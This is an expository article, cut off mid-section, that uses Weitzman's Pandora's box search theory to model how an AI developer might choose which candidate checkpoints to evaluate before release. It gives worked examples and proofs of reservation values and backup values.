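# Pandora's rule for choosing which candidate AI models to evaluate before release

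## The release decision as a search problem

Pandora's rule is a procedure for searching among alternatives of uncertain value when there is a fee to inspect each one and the searcher will keep only one. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1979) described a searcher, Pandora, who faces closed boxes, pays a fee to open each one she chooses, and keeps the best reward she finds. The rule gives each box a score called its reservation value, which is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. Pandora opens boxes in descending order of score and stops once the best reward she has found exceeds the score of every unopened box.

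An AI company faces a similar decision before a release. It often has several versions of a model, can pay to test some of them, and will release at most one. Treating this decision as Pandora's problem is an interpretation, because Weitzman wrote about research projects, job search and shopping for the lowest price, and later theorists wrote about students choosing schools and firms hiring staff. Their theorems apply to AI releases only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

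### Where the candidates come from

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one of those steps. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a single training run can produce many models that the developer could release. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every step of its final training stage and keeps the one that scores highest on a set of held-out questions.

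Training does not always improve a model steadily in every respect, so the last checkpoint may not be the best one to release. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the last checkpoint in its review of how developers manage reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good responses. It describes the choice among checkpoints as a balance between the cost of evaluating them and the risk of keeping a weaker model.

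*Paritok-4B* (2026) documents how developers chose which checkpoint to release of a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. They trained the model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. They compared the last five on 100 held-out samples, then tried the ones they kept on live traffic. The final checkpoint, at step 2,538, matched the teacher's text most closely, but the developers released the one from step 2,000 because it alone passed all four tests on real workloads. Training optimised the model to imitate the teacher, which was an imperfect proxy for usefulness.

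Sometimes no checkpoint passes every test. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers fixed a selection rule in advance and then found that none of their checkpoints met it. They waived one test item about the model's identity and released the checkpoint from step 700, which still failed that item.

Candidates can also differ in their training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model, which becomes the launch candidate. A different selection of changes would produce a different candidate.

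### What an evaluation costs

The most visible cost of evaluating a model is money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for automated tests. One run of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 on a leading model. One run of PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. AI agents' performance varies between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Running PaperBench eight times costs more than $75,000.

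Evaluating multiple checkpoints multiplies these costs again. Pythia, a family of models built for research, has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, and the article cites an earlier finding that evaluation across checkpoints may cost more than the initial training. But according to the article, the cost of evaluation still looks negligible for a model that cost $50 million or more to train. The largest developers are therefore probably shorter of people and time than of money.

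Several tests need people. OpenAI has internal experts spend significant time with each new model before launch to catch problems that automated tests miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models for 16 hours of work on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the results. Other tests need calendar time. OpenAI tries a promising model on a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the existing model. Meanwhile, most users wait for any improvement the new model offers.

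Developers already limit how much evaluation they do. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training as well as the version it intends to release, but for some models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious studies because it considers them unlikely to change its risk assessment. The mathematical theory is based on the same principle, that an evaluation is worth running only if its result could change what the developer does.

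### The model

Suppose a developer has *n* candidates. Candidate *i* has a value *xᵢ*, which is what releasing it would be worth to the developer before subtracting any evaluation costs. The value is a single number, so the developer must already have decided how to trade helpfulness against safety, speed and everything else it cares about. The developer doesn't know *xᵢ* but knows the probability distribution it is drawn from. In practice, that knowledge would have to come from inexpensive signals. For example, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint on the hardest examples from its most recent stretch of training, and the developer can then evaluate the top scorer further.

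The developer can pay a cost *cᵢ* to evaluate candidate *i*, which reveals *xᵢ* exactly. It evaluates candidates one at a time, and after each result it decides whether to continue and which candidate to evaluate next. The candidates are independent, so a result for one carries no information about another. Evaluated candidates stay available, so the developer can return to an early one after seeing several worse ones. The developer releases at most one candidate.

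The developer always has a fallback, which is the best option already in hand. At the start, this is usually the model it currently offers. After some evaluations, it may be the best candidate found so far. Developers can fall back on an existing model in practice. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users, OpenAI returned them to an earlier version within days.

The payoff is the value of the chosen option minus all evaluation costs, including those for candidates the developer passes over. The developer wants the plan with the highest expected payoff. Weitzman's original version also gives each box a time lag and discounts later rewards. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) states the simpler version that most later work uses, which has no lag, so any loss from delay has to be included in *cᵢ*.

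Weitzman called many of these assumptions unrealistic and listed correlated rewards, parallel search and risk aversion among his omissions. Correlation is an obvious worry for checkpoints from one training run, because they share most of their history.

Much of what follows depends on whether a developer may release a candidate it has not evaluated. In Weitzman's problem, Pandora can take a reward only from a box she has opened. The equivalent for a developer is mandatory evaluation, in which it may release only a candidate it has evaluated. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement, a variant that Beyhaghi and Cai call "nonobligatory inspection". Her leading example is a student with offers from several schools, who can spend time and effort visiting each one but can also accept a place without visiting. For a developer, this is optional evaluation,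 in which it may release a candidate unexamined. Even a neglected checkpoint usually goes through some cheap automated tests, so "unexamined" is best read as "without the costly stage of evaluation".

The difference is easy to see in the equations. Let *S* be the set of candidates not yet evaluated and *y* the value of the fallback. Because the candidates are independent, *S* and *y* together contain everything about the past that matters for the next decision. Write *V*(*S*, *y*) for the expected payoff, from that point on, of the best possible plan. Under mandatory evaluation,

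*V*(*S*, *y*) = the largest of: *y*; and, for each *i* in *S*, −*cᵢ* + E[*V*(*S* without *i*, max(*y*, *xᵢ*))].

The developer either stops with *y* or pays to evaluate some candidate and carries on with one fewer candidate and a fallback at least as good as before. Under optional evaluation the list of choices is longer:

*V*(*S*, *y*) = the largest of: *y*; *μᵢ* for each *i* in *S*; and, for each *i* in *S*, −*cᵢ* + E[*V*(*S* without *i*, max(*y*, *xᵢ*))].

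Here *μᵢ* is candidate *i*'s mean value, which is what the developer can expect from releasing it without evaluating it. In principle, the developer can find the best plan by solving either equation for every set of one candidate, then every set of two, and so on. Ten candidates make 1,023 such sets, and the developer must solve the equation for each set with every fallback that could arise. Weitzman described the computation as "a combinatoric task of unwieldy proportions" for all but very small numbers of boxes. A developer would much rather have a score it can compute for each candidate separately.

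### Three candidates and an obvious ranking

The following example adapts Doval's example with three schools, which builds on earlier work by Postl. Each evaluation costs 0.25, and the initial fallback is worth 0.

| Candidate | Possible values (probability) | Mean value | Mean value ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.25), 2 (0.50), 5 (0.25) | 2.50 | 10.0 |
| B | 0 (0.50), 3 (0.50) | 1.50 | 6.0 |
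| C | 0 (2/3), 1.8 (17/60), 10 (0.05) | 1.01 | 4.04 |

Doval sets C's middle value at 1.5. Raising it to 1.8 removes an exact tie between two orders of evaluation when evaluation is optional.

A is dependable and never worse than the fallback. B has an even chance of turning out well. C is most likely worthless, but it has a one-in-twenty chance of being worth twice as much as A or B could be at best.

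Suppose the developer evaluates A and finds a value of 2, then evaluates B, finds a value of 3, and releases B. Its payoff is 3 − 0.50 = 2.50. The 0.50 includes the 0.25 it spent evaluating A, even though it doesn't release A.

The two regimes differ even when A is the only candidate. A is worth at least 1 and the fallback is worth 0, so the developer will release A whatever the evaluation shows. It expects 2.50 if evaluation is optional, because it can release A unexamined, but 2.25 if evaluation is mandatory, because it must first pay for a result that cannot change its choice. The same holds for B alone and for C alone, since neither can be worth less than 0. Evaluation is worth its cost in this example only because a poor result for one candidate lets the developer choose another.

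The natural way to order the three evaluations is to divide each candidate's expected value by the cost of evaluating it and start with the highest ratio. Because the costs are equal here, this ranks the candidates by expected value, in the order A, B, C.

This ranking is exactly right when every candidate either succeeds, with the same value *R*, or fails and is worth nothing, so that the developer stops at its first success. Suppose two such candidates have success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and evaluation costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, and each is worth evaluating if the other fails. The chance that at least one succeeds is the same in either order, so only the expected cost matters. Starting with the first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂ on average, and starting with the second costs *c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*c*₁. The first order costs less exactly when *p*₁/*c*₁ is greater than *p*₂/*c*₂. Multiplying both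 sides by *R* turns this into a comparison of expected value per unit of cost. Weitzman derives the same ranking, by success probability per dollar, as a special case of his rule, and notes that it is also the known solution to the problem of where to look first for a lost object.

A, B and C do not fit that case, because their best values are 5, 3 and 10, but the ranking still does fairly well. If the developer evaluates all three and releases the best, the expected value of the best is 3.378 and the evaluations cost 0.75, for an expected payoff of 2.628. The developer can improve on this by stopping whenever A is worth 5. B cannot beat 5, and C has a one-in-twenty chance of adding another 5, so stopping gives up 0.25 in expected value but saves 0.50 in evaluation costs. A is worth 5 a quarter of the time, so stopping then raises the expected payoff by 0.0625. If A is worth only 1 or 2,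 evaluating both B and C is better than stopping. Working down the list with this stopping rule therefore has an expected payoff of about 2.69 under either regime, compared with 2.50 for releasing A unexamined where that is allowed.

The developer can work down the list if no other plan does better than 2.69, including plans that start with B or C and plans that choose the second candidate based on the first result.

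## The proof that ranking works when every released model must be evaluated

When evaluation is mandatory, the best plan is to evaluate C, then A, then B, and to stop early if a result is good enough. Its expected payoff is about 2.713, compared with 2.691 for the order A, B, C. C goes first because it has the highest reservation value, even though it has the lowest expected value of the three and the lowest ratio of expected value to cost.

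### The reservation value

Suppose only one candidate is left to evaluate. Its value *X* is unknown, its evaluation costs *c*, and the developer has a fallback worth *y*. If the developer stops, it gets *y*. If it evaluates the candidate, it can release whichever option is better, so it expects E[max(*X*, *y*)] − *c*. Evaluating therefore changes its expected payoff by

E[max(*X* − *y*, 0)] − *c*.

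The first term is the expected improvement over the fallback. Outcomes below *y* count as zero because the developer still has the fallback after a disappointing result. A better fallback leaves less room for improvement, so this term falls towards zero as *y* rises. As long as the evaluation costs something, there is exactly one fallback value at which the expected improvement equals the cost. That value is the reservation value *s*:

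E[max(*X* − *s*, 0)] = *c*.

The evaluation is worth its cost only if the fallback is below *s*. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation in a system that assigns each question to one of several AI models. The equation helps determine when a better estimate of how well a model would answer is worth its cost.

The equation is easy to solve when a candidate has only a few possible values. For A, if *s* lies between 2 and 5, only the outcome 5 improves on *s*. That outcome has probability 0.25, so 0.25 × (5 − *s*) = 0.25 and *s* = 4. This is within the assumed range, so it is the solution. For B, 0.5 × (3 − *s*) = 0.25 gives *s* = 2.5. For C, 0.05 × (10 − *s*) = 0.25 gives *s* = 5.

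| Candidate | Mean value ÷ cost | Reservation value | Place in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 4.0 | second |
| B | 6.0 | 2.5 | third |
| C | 4.04 | 5.0 | first |

Under Pandora's rule, the developer evaluates candidates in descending order of reservation value (Weitzman's selection rule) and stops once the best option it already has exceeds every remaining reservation value (his stopping rule). Each reservation value depends only on that candidate's own distribution and cost, so the developer can write down the whole order before the first evaluation, and the results affect only how many candidates it evaluates.

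In the example, the developer evaluates C first. If C is worth 10, the developer releases it. Otherwise the developer's best option so far is worth at most 1.8, which is below A's reservation value of 4, so the developer evaluates A. If A is worth 5, the developer releases A, because 5 exceeds B's reservation value. If A is worth 1 or 2, the developer evaluates B and releases the best of the three.

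Under this plan, the developer spends about 0.666 on evaluation on average, compared with 0.625 under the order A, B, C, but the model it releases is worth 3.378 on average instead of 3.316. The developer evaluates C first even though it releases C only about 9% of the time, compared with about 56% for A and 36% for B.

The initial fallback can rule out candidates. If the developer's current model were worth 4.5 instead of 0, only C would be worth evaluating. A has more than twice C's mean value, but its one-in-four chance of adding 0.5 gives an expected gain of 0.125, which is less than its evaluation cost of 0.25.

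Stopping at the right time can matter much more than it does in this example. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) describes a search with many alternatives, each very unlikely to succeed but very valuable if it does. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1,000, is otherwise worthless, and costs 0.9 to evaluate. With enough candidates, a developer that evaluates them one at a time until it finds a success expects a payoff of about 100. If it has to choose the number of evaluations in advance, its best choice is about 105, with an expected payoff of about 5.

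### Weitzman's two technologies

Weitzman introduced the rule with an example in which the project that looks better should be developed second. A research department wants a cheaper way to produce a commodity. It can develop either or both of two technologies, called alpha and omega, but will use at most one. Each project takes time, and the interest rate is 10% per period, so later savings are worth less.

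| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Periods needed | 1 | 2 |
| Possible savings (probability) | 55 (0.5), 100 (0.5) | 0 (0.8), 240 (0.2) |
| Average saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Expected payoff if researched alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Expected payoff of the best plan that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The department should research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper and faster to develop and has a higher average saving, a higher minimum and less variance. The department would also lose far more if alpha were unavailable than if omega were.

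To account for the delay, Weitzman multiplies whatever the searcher will have after the evaluation by a discount factor. Solving his version of the equation gives reservation values of about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The gain from choosing the right order is only about 0.4.

The reason for the order is clearer without the delays, where Beyhaghi and Cai give reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. If the department starts with alpha, it will go on to research omega whatever it finds, because even a saving of 100 is below 140. If it starts with omega, it has a one-in-five chance of finding a saving of 240, and can then skip alpha. Both orders lead to the same final technology, but starting with omega saves alpha's cost of 15 a fifth of the time, or 3 on average, which raises the expected payoff from 75 to 78.

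### Why no other plan does better

These examples compare only a few plans. A developer could also use a more elaborate plan in which each result determines the next candidate. Kleinberg and colleagues give a short proof that no such plan can beat Pandora's rule. They find an upper limit on the payoff of any plan, then show that Pandora's rule reaches it.

The first step is to divide each candidate's value *xᵢ* into two parts. The capped value *κᵢ* is the smaller of *xᵢ* and the reservation value *sᵢ*. The excess *bᵢ* is the amount by which *xᵢ* exceeds *sᵢ*, or zero if it doesn't. If A is worth 5, its capped value is 4 and its excess is 1. By the definition of the reservation value, the expected excess equals the evaluation cost, E[*bᵢ*] = *cᵢ*.

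Singla (2022), in *Pandora's Box and Index Policies*, explains the split as a deal with an investor, who pays for the evaluation and in return keeps any value above *sᵢ*. The deal is fair because the investor's expected gain equals the cost of the evaluation. The developer no longer pays for evaluations, but it can never receive more than the capped value. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same arrangement as selling a call option, a contract that gives its buyer any gain above a set price. The investor breaks even only if the developer releases every evaluated candidate that turns out to be worth more than its reservation value. Otherwise, the investor has paid for an excess that nobody receives.

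For any plan, let *eᵢ* equal 1 if the developer evaluates candidate *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *rᵢ* equal 1 if it releases candidate *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The payoff is the sum of *rᵢxᵢ* − *eᵢcᵢ* over all candidates. The initial fallback counts as one more option, with no evaluation cost and a capped value equal to its value.

The developer decides whether to evaluate candidate *i* before it sees *xᵢ*, and results for other candidates tell it nothing about *xᵢ*. The decision is therefore independent of the excess, which means that the expected cost E[*eᵢcᵢ*] equals E[*eᵢbᵢ*]. Replacing the cost with the excess, and *xᵢ* with *κᵢ* + *bᵢ*, gives

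expected payoff = E[sum of *rᵢκᵢ* − (*eᵢ* − *rᵢ*)*bᵢ*].

Under mandatory evaluation, the developer can release only a candidate it has evaluated, so *eᵢ* − *rᵢ* is never negative and the second term can only reduce the payoff. Since the developer chooses one option, the first term cannot add up to more than the highest capped value. No plan can therefore have an expected payoff above E[max *κᵢ*], the expected highest capped value.

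A plan can fall short of this limit only by finding an excess and then releasing something else, or by releasing an option that does not have the highest capped value. Pandora's rule never does either, so it reaches the limit.

Suppose the developer follows the rule and finds that candidate *i* is worth more than *sᵢ*. Every unevaluated candidate has a reservation value of at most *sᵢ*, so the search ends. Every earlier option was worth at most *sᵢ*, since otherwise the search would have ended before the developer evaluated *i*. Candidate *i* is therefore the best available option, so the developer releases it and receives all of its value above *sᵢ*.

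Let *i* be the candidate the developer releases and *j* any other. The capped value of *j* is at most *xᵢ*. If the developer evaluated *j*, it found a value no higher than *xᵢ*, and if it didn't, it stopped because *xᵢ* was at least as high as *sⱼ*. The capped value of *j* is also at most *sᵢ*. If the developer evaluated *j* before *i*, it found a value of at most *sᵢ*, because otherwise it would have stopped before evaluating *i*. If *j* comes after *i* in the order, its reservation value is at most *sᵢ*. The capped value of *i* is the smaller of *xᵢ* and *sᵢ*, so the capped value of *j* is no higher than that of *i*. The same reasoning applies when the initial fallback is one of the two options, which completes the proof.

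For the three candidates, the limit is the sum of four contributions. C has a capped value of 5 with probability 0.05, which contributes 0.25. When C's capped value is lower, A may have a capped value of 4, which contributes 0.95. When neither happens, B may have a capped value of 2.5, which contributes 0.891. The remaining cases contribute 0.622. The limit is therefore 2.713, which equals the expected payoff of evaluating C, A and B in that order.

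The same calculation explains why the order A, B, C earns about 0.022 less:

- When A is worth 5, the developer stops with a capped value of 4, although C has a one-in-twenty chance of a capped value of 5. This costs 0.0125 on average.
- When B is worth 3 and the developer then finds that C is worth 10, it releases C and wastes B's excess of 0.5. This costs 0.0094 on average.

Weitzman proved the result differently, by induction on the number of closed boxes. He assumed that the rule was optimal for *m* boxes and considered a plan for *m* + 1 that opened the wrong box first. He then showed that an alternative plan starting with the box with the highest reservation value had a higher expected payoff. His argument takes several pages of algebra, but it allows for delays, which the version by Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out. Beyhaghi and Cai trace the idea of capping values to a 1992 proof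 by Richard Weber and note that other economists discovered it independently.

Weber's proof concerned the Gittins index, a score for choosing which of several independent random processes to advance next. The reservation value is a special case of this index. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, note that the general theorem predates Weitzman's, but that he obtained his result independently and researchers noticed the connection only later. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the principle behind both the index and the reservation value as comparing each uncertain option with an equally good certain one.

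### When an evaluation has several stages

Developers can often divide an evaluation into a cheap first stage and an expensive second one, and drop a candidate that does badly in the first. Pandora's rule still works if the developer recalculates a candidate's reservation value after each stage. Kleinberg and colleagues showed this for searches in which a candidate must complete every stage before the searcher can choose it. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to cases in which the searcher can also keep some intermediate results.

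The developer starts at the last stage and works backwards. At each stage, it takes the capped value of the later stages, or the current stage's result if that is higher and could be released. It then finds the reservation value at which the expected improvement equals the cost of the current stage, and caps the value there.

Suppose the developer can split C's evaluation into a first test costing 0.05, which reveals only whether C is worthless, and a second costing 0.20, which reveals its exact value. C must complete both before release. C passes the first test one time in three, and then has a 15% chance of being worth 10 and an 85% chance of being worth 1.8. The reservation value for the second test solves 0.15 × (10 − *s*) = 0.20, so it is about 8.67. The initial reservation value is calculated with C's value capped at 8.67. C has a 5% chance of reaching that cap, so the equation is 0.05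 × (8.67 − *s*) = 0.05, which gives about 7.67. Splitting the evaluation raises C's initial reservation value from 5 to 7.67, even though the two tests together still cost 0.25, because the developer pays for the second test only a third of the time.

In one application that Vu and colleagues consider, each candidate is a training configuration and its stages are successive checkpoints. Results within a run can depend on each other in any way, but results from different runs must be independent.

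### Where expected value per cost fails, and where it works

When every evaluation has the same cost *c*, ranking by the ratio of expected value to cost gives the same order whatever *c* is, but the best order for A, B and C depends on *c*. For *c* up to about 0.4, the reservation values are 5 − 4*c* for A, 3 − 2*c* for B and 10 − 20*c* for C. C's falls fastest as *c* rises because the developer would need 20 evaluations of candidates like C, on average, to find one worth 10.

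C should therefore go first only while *c* is below 0.3125. Between 0.3125 and about 0.389, the best order is A, C, B. Above that it is A, B, C, which matches the ranking by ratio. Starting with a model that is unlikely to do well becomes less attractive as evaluations get more expensive.

When costs differ, ranking by the ratio can do much worse. Suppose one candidate is certain to be worth 9 and costs 8 to evaluate, while another is certain to be worth 100 and costs 90. The developer must pay to evaluate either one before releasing it, even though it would learn nothing. The ratios of value to cost are 1.125 and 1.111, so the developer starts with the cheaper candidate. Evaluating the other one too then raises its payoff slightly, from 1 to 100 − 98 = 2. The reservation values are 1 and 10, so Pandora's rule starts with the more expensive candidate and stops there, for a payoff of 10. If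 the more expensive candidate were instead worth 1,000 and cost 990, and the cheaper one cost 8.9, the ratio order would yield 1.1 and Pandora's rule would still yield 10. Similar examples can make the ratio order's payoff an arbitrarily small fraction of the best plan's.

A related ratio is used in Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning systems that are expensive to test. The method uses results so far to predict how untested settings would perform, then chooses the next one to try. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies expected improvement per unit of cost as the most popular way to account for costs. Unlike expected value per cost, this ratio changes as the best result so far improves. But it too gives the same choices whether every test costs 0.0001 or 1,000,000.

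Astudillo and Jiang (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, proved that the ratio can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy. They studied searches with a fixed budget and costs that may be unknown in advance, so their theorem does not apply directly to Pandora's problem. According to Xie and colleagues, the ratio works well on many practical problems but fails when it leads searchers to test too many cheap, low-value options. They propose using the reservation value instead. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds the matching stopping rule, which ends the search when no remaining option's expected improvement is worth its cost.

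Subtracting the cost instead of dividing by it doesn't solve the problem. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the searcher already has 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first has a 50% chance of containing 14, the second has a 20% chance of containing 18, and both are otherwise empty. Opening only the first improves the expected payoff by 1, and opening only the second improves it by 0.6. Yet opening the second box first, and then the other if it is empty, earns 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. The reservation values, 13 for the second box and 12 for the first, give the right order. The one-step calculation gets it wrong because it assumes that the search ends after the next box.

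The loss can be far larger. *The Price of Information in Combinatorial Optimization* (2017) describes many cheap boxes and one expensive box, all with the same expected improvement after costs. In one version, each cheap box costs 1 and has a 1% chance of containing 10,000, while the expensive box costs 9,901 and certainly contains 10,000, so opening any one box has an expected gain of 99. A searcher that breaks the tie in favour of the expensive box gains 99 and stops. A searcher that opens cheap boxes until it finds the prize needs about 100 attempts on average and has an expected gain of about 9,900. The reservation values are 99 for the expensive box and 9,900 for each cheap one.

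The reservation value also explains why a ratio works when every success is worth the same amount *R* and every failure is worth nothing. If a candidate succeeds with probability *p*, its reservation value solves *p*(*R* − *s*) = *c*, so

*s* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

Because *R* is the same for every candidate, ranking by *s* gives the same order as ranking by *p*/*c*. This case could apply to a developer that needs a model to pass a fixed set of tests and gains nothing from a wider margin.

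The ratio is unreliable when the size of the success varies. Weitzman rewrites the reservation value as the expected net gain, *pR* − *c*, divided by *p*, so if two candidates have the same expected net gain, the one less likely to succeed should go first. For example, with an evaluation cost of 0.25, a one-in-two chance of 2.5 and a one-in-ten chance of 12.5 both have an expected net gain of 1, but their reservation values are 2 and 10.

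### Why bad outcomes do not affect the order

The equation that defines a reservation value uses only the outcomes above that value, so rearranging the outcomes below it doesn't change the reservation value. C's middle value is 1.8 in this example and 1.5 in Doval's, but its reservation value is 5 in both.

Weitzman explains this by asking why a searcher would open a particular box now instead of later. The only reason is that it might contain something good enough to end the search, and that possibility doesn't depend on how bad the poor results are. Their severity can still affect the expected payoff of the whole plan, because the developer may eventually have to choose among several poor results.

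Riskier candidates tend to go first for the same reason. Consider two candidates with the same mean value as A, 2.5, and the same evaluation cost. The first has a certain value, so its reservation value is 2.25, the mean minus the cost. The second has a one-in-four chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, which gives it a reservation value of 9. A's reservation value is 4. Spreading out a candidate's possible values without changing their mean can raise its expected improvement over a fallback but never lower it, because the developer benefits from better results and can discard worse ones. Weitzman concluded that unlikely but very valuable prospects "should be prime candidates for early investigation".

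A candidate's rank also depends on how much its evaluation reveals. *Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026) studies searches in which opening a box may give only partial information about its value. The searcher then ranks boxes by the values it could expect after seeing the result. For a box with two possible values, the reservation value ranges from the mean minus the cost, if the inspection reveals nothing, to the higher value minus *c*/*p*, if it reveals everything. For B, that range is 1.25 to 2.5. A candidate can therefore rank lower because its test is uninformative, even if it is no worse than before.

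Bad outcomes do not affect a candidate's place in the ranking, even when they are severe. Suppose C's most likely value were −100 instead of 0 because releasing it would do serious harm. Its mean value would fall from 1.01 to about −66, and a ranking by expected value would put it last. Its reservation value would still be 5, so the developer should still evaluate it first. The expected payoff of the whole plan would still be 2.713, because A is always a better choice than a harmful C. This holds only if the evaluation reveals the harm and the developer cannot release C without evaluating it.

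## Why no single score works once evaluation is optional

If the developer may release C without evaluating it, C's bad outcomes start to matter. They don't affect its reservation value, which is based on only two choices, evaluating a candidate and keeping the fallback. Optional evaluation adds a third choice, releasing the candidate without evaluating it, and the appeal of that choice depends on how bad the candidate might be.

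### The backup value

Suppose again that the developer has one candidate, with unknown value *X*, mean *μ* and evaluation cost *c*, and a fallback worth *y*. Evaluating the candidate is better than keeping the fallback when *y* is below the reservation value *s*, but the developer can now also release the candidate unexamined, for *μ* on average. Compared with releasing the candidate unexamined, evaluating it changes the expected payoff by

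E[max(*y* − *X*, 0)] − *c*.

The first term is the expected loss that the evaluation prevents. If the candidate turns out to be worse than the fallback, a developer that has evaluated it can keep the fallback instead. Outcomes above *y* count as zero because the developer would release the candidate either way. A better fallback makes the evaluation more useful as a safeguard, so this term rises with *y*, and exactly one fallback value makes it equal to the cost. Doval calls this the backup value *b*:

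E[max(*b* − *X*, 0)] = *c*.

The equation mirrors the one for the reservation value, using only the outcomes below *b*. For A, if *b* lies between 1 and 2, the only outcome below it is 1, which has probability 0.25. The equation is then 0.25 × (*b* − 1) = 0.25, so *b* = 2. The same method gives 0.5 for B and 0.375 for C. If C's most likely value were −100 instead of 0, its backup value would fall to about −99.6.

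When *b* is below *s*, the two cutoffs divide the possible fallbacks into three regions. Below *b*, the developer should release the candidate unexamined. Between *b* and *s*, it should evaluate the candidate and release the better option. Above *s*, it should keep the fallback. A has a backup value of 2 and a reservation value of 4, so the following fallbacks cover all three regions:

| Fallback | Payoff from keeping it | Expected payoff from releasing A unexamined | Expected payoff from evaluating A | Best choice |
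|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.375 | release A unexamined |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 | evaluate A |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.375 | keep the fallback |

With a fallback of 1.5, an evaluation helps only if A is worth 1, in which case it saves 0.5. The average gain is 0.125, less than the evaluation's cost of 0.25. With a fallback of 4.5, an evaluation helps only if A is worth 5, and the average gain is again 0.125. With a fallback of 3, A has a one-in-four chance of adding 2, so the evaluation is worth 0.5, twice its cost.

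*Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) restates the rule for a buyer looking for the lowest price, which reverses the order of the regions. It also extends the capped value to include the backup value. In the developer's terms, any outcome above *s* counts as *s*, to account for the cost of an evaluation, and any outcome below *b* counts as *b*, to account for the saving from skipping the evaluation.

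For A, the outcomes 1, 2 and 5 become 2, 2 and 4, which keeps the mean at 2.5. For the three fallbacks in the table, the larger of this adjusted value and the fallback has an expected value of 2.5, 3.25 and 4.5, which equals the payoff from the best choice in each row.

### When an evaluation is worth most

Without an evaluation, the developer would choose whichever is larger, *y* or *μ*. Before subtracting its cost, an evaluation is therefore worth

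E[max(*X*, *y*)] − max(*μ*, *y*).

When the fallback *y* is below the candidate's mean, the value of an evaluation is the expected loss it prevents, which rises with *y*. When *y* is above the mean, the value is the expected improvement, which falls as *y* rises. An evaluation is therefore worth most when the fallback equals the mean. As Doval explains, the developer then cannot tell which option is better without more information. For A, the maximum value is 0.625, at a fallback of 2.5.

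The fallback is often the result of an earlier evaluation, so one candidate's result can determine whether another is worth evaluating. *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a buyer comparing two suppliers. Each supplier is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, and a report revealing a supplier's value costs 1.

Once the buyer has bought one report, the second is worth buying only if the first shows 5, which equals the other supplier's mean. The second report then raises the expected value of the buyer's choice by 5/3. It is worthless if the first report shows 0, because the buyer will choose the other supplier anyway, or 10, because the other supplier cannot be better.

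For the same reason, making rival candidates cheaper to evaluate can make a developer more willing to evaluate the one it already favours. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (Chawla, Christou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a favourite that is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and nine other alternatives that each have a one-in-ten chance of being worth 10. If the searcher cannot inspect the nine, its best fallback is to take one unexamined, which is worth 1 on average. Inspecting the favourite is then worth only 0.5. If the searcher can inspect the nine for free, it finds at least one worth 10 about 61% of the time, and in those cases inspecting the favourite is worth 5. When inspection is mandatory, making the others cheaper to inspect can never make the searcher more likely to inspect the favourite.

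The peak also limits what a developer should ever pay for an evaluation. If A's evaluation costs 0.7, its reservation value falls to 2.2 and its backup value rises to 2.6. Because the reservation value is now below the backup value, evaluating A is not the best choice at any fallback. The developer should release A unexamined if the fallback is below 2.5 and keep the fallback if it is above.

Doval proves that this limit still holds when there are other candidates. If an evaluation costs at least as much as its peak value, some best plan never includes it, and the developer can treat that candidate as another fallback worth its mean. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result and explain it by imagining that the searcher keeps the candidate as an unexamined fallback while looking elsewhere. A good evaluation result can then add at most the amount by which the candidate's value exceeds its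 mean, and a bad result adds nothing.

The limit is half the average distance of a candidate's value from its mean, so it depends on uncertainty and not on how good the candidate is. If the value is certain, the limit is zero. The limit is 0.625 for A and 0.75 for B, even though A has the higher mean. Under mandatory evaluation with a fallback of 0, the developer would pay up to 2.5 to evaluate A if A were the only candidate, because it could not release A otherwise.

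### Doval's proof

An index rule scores each candidate from its own features alone and always acts on the highest score. Pandora's rule is an index rule that scores an unevaluated candidate at its reservation value and an option of known value, such as the fallback, at that known value.

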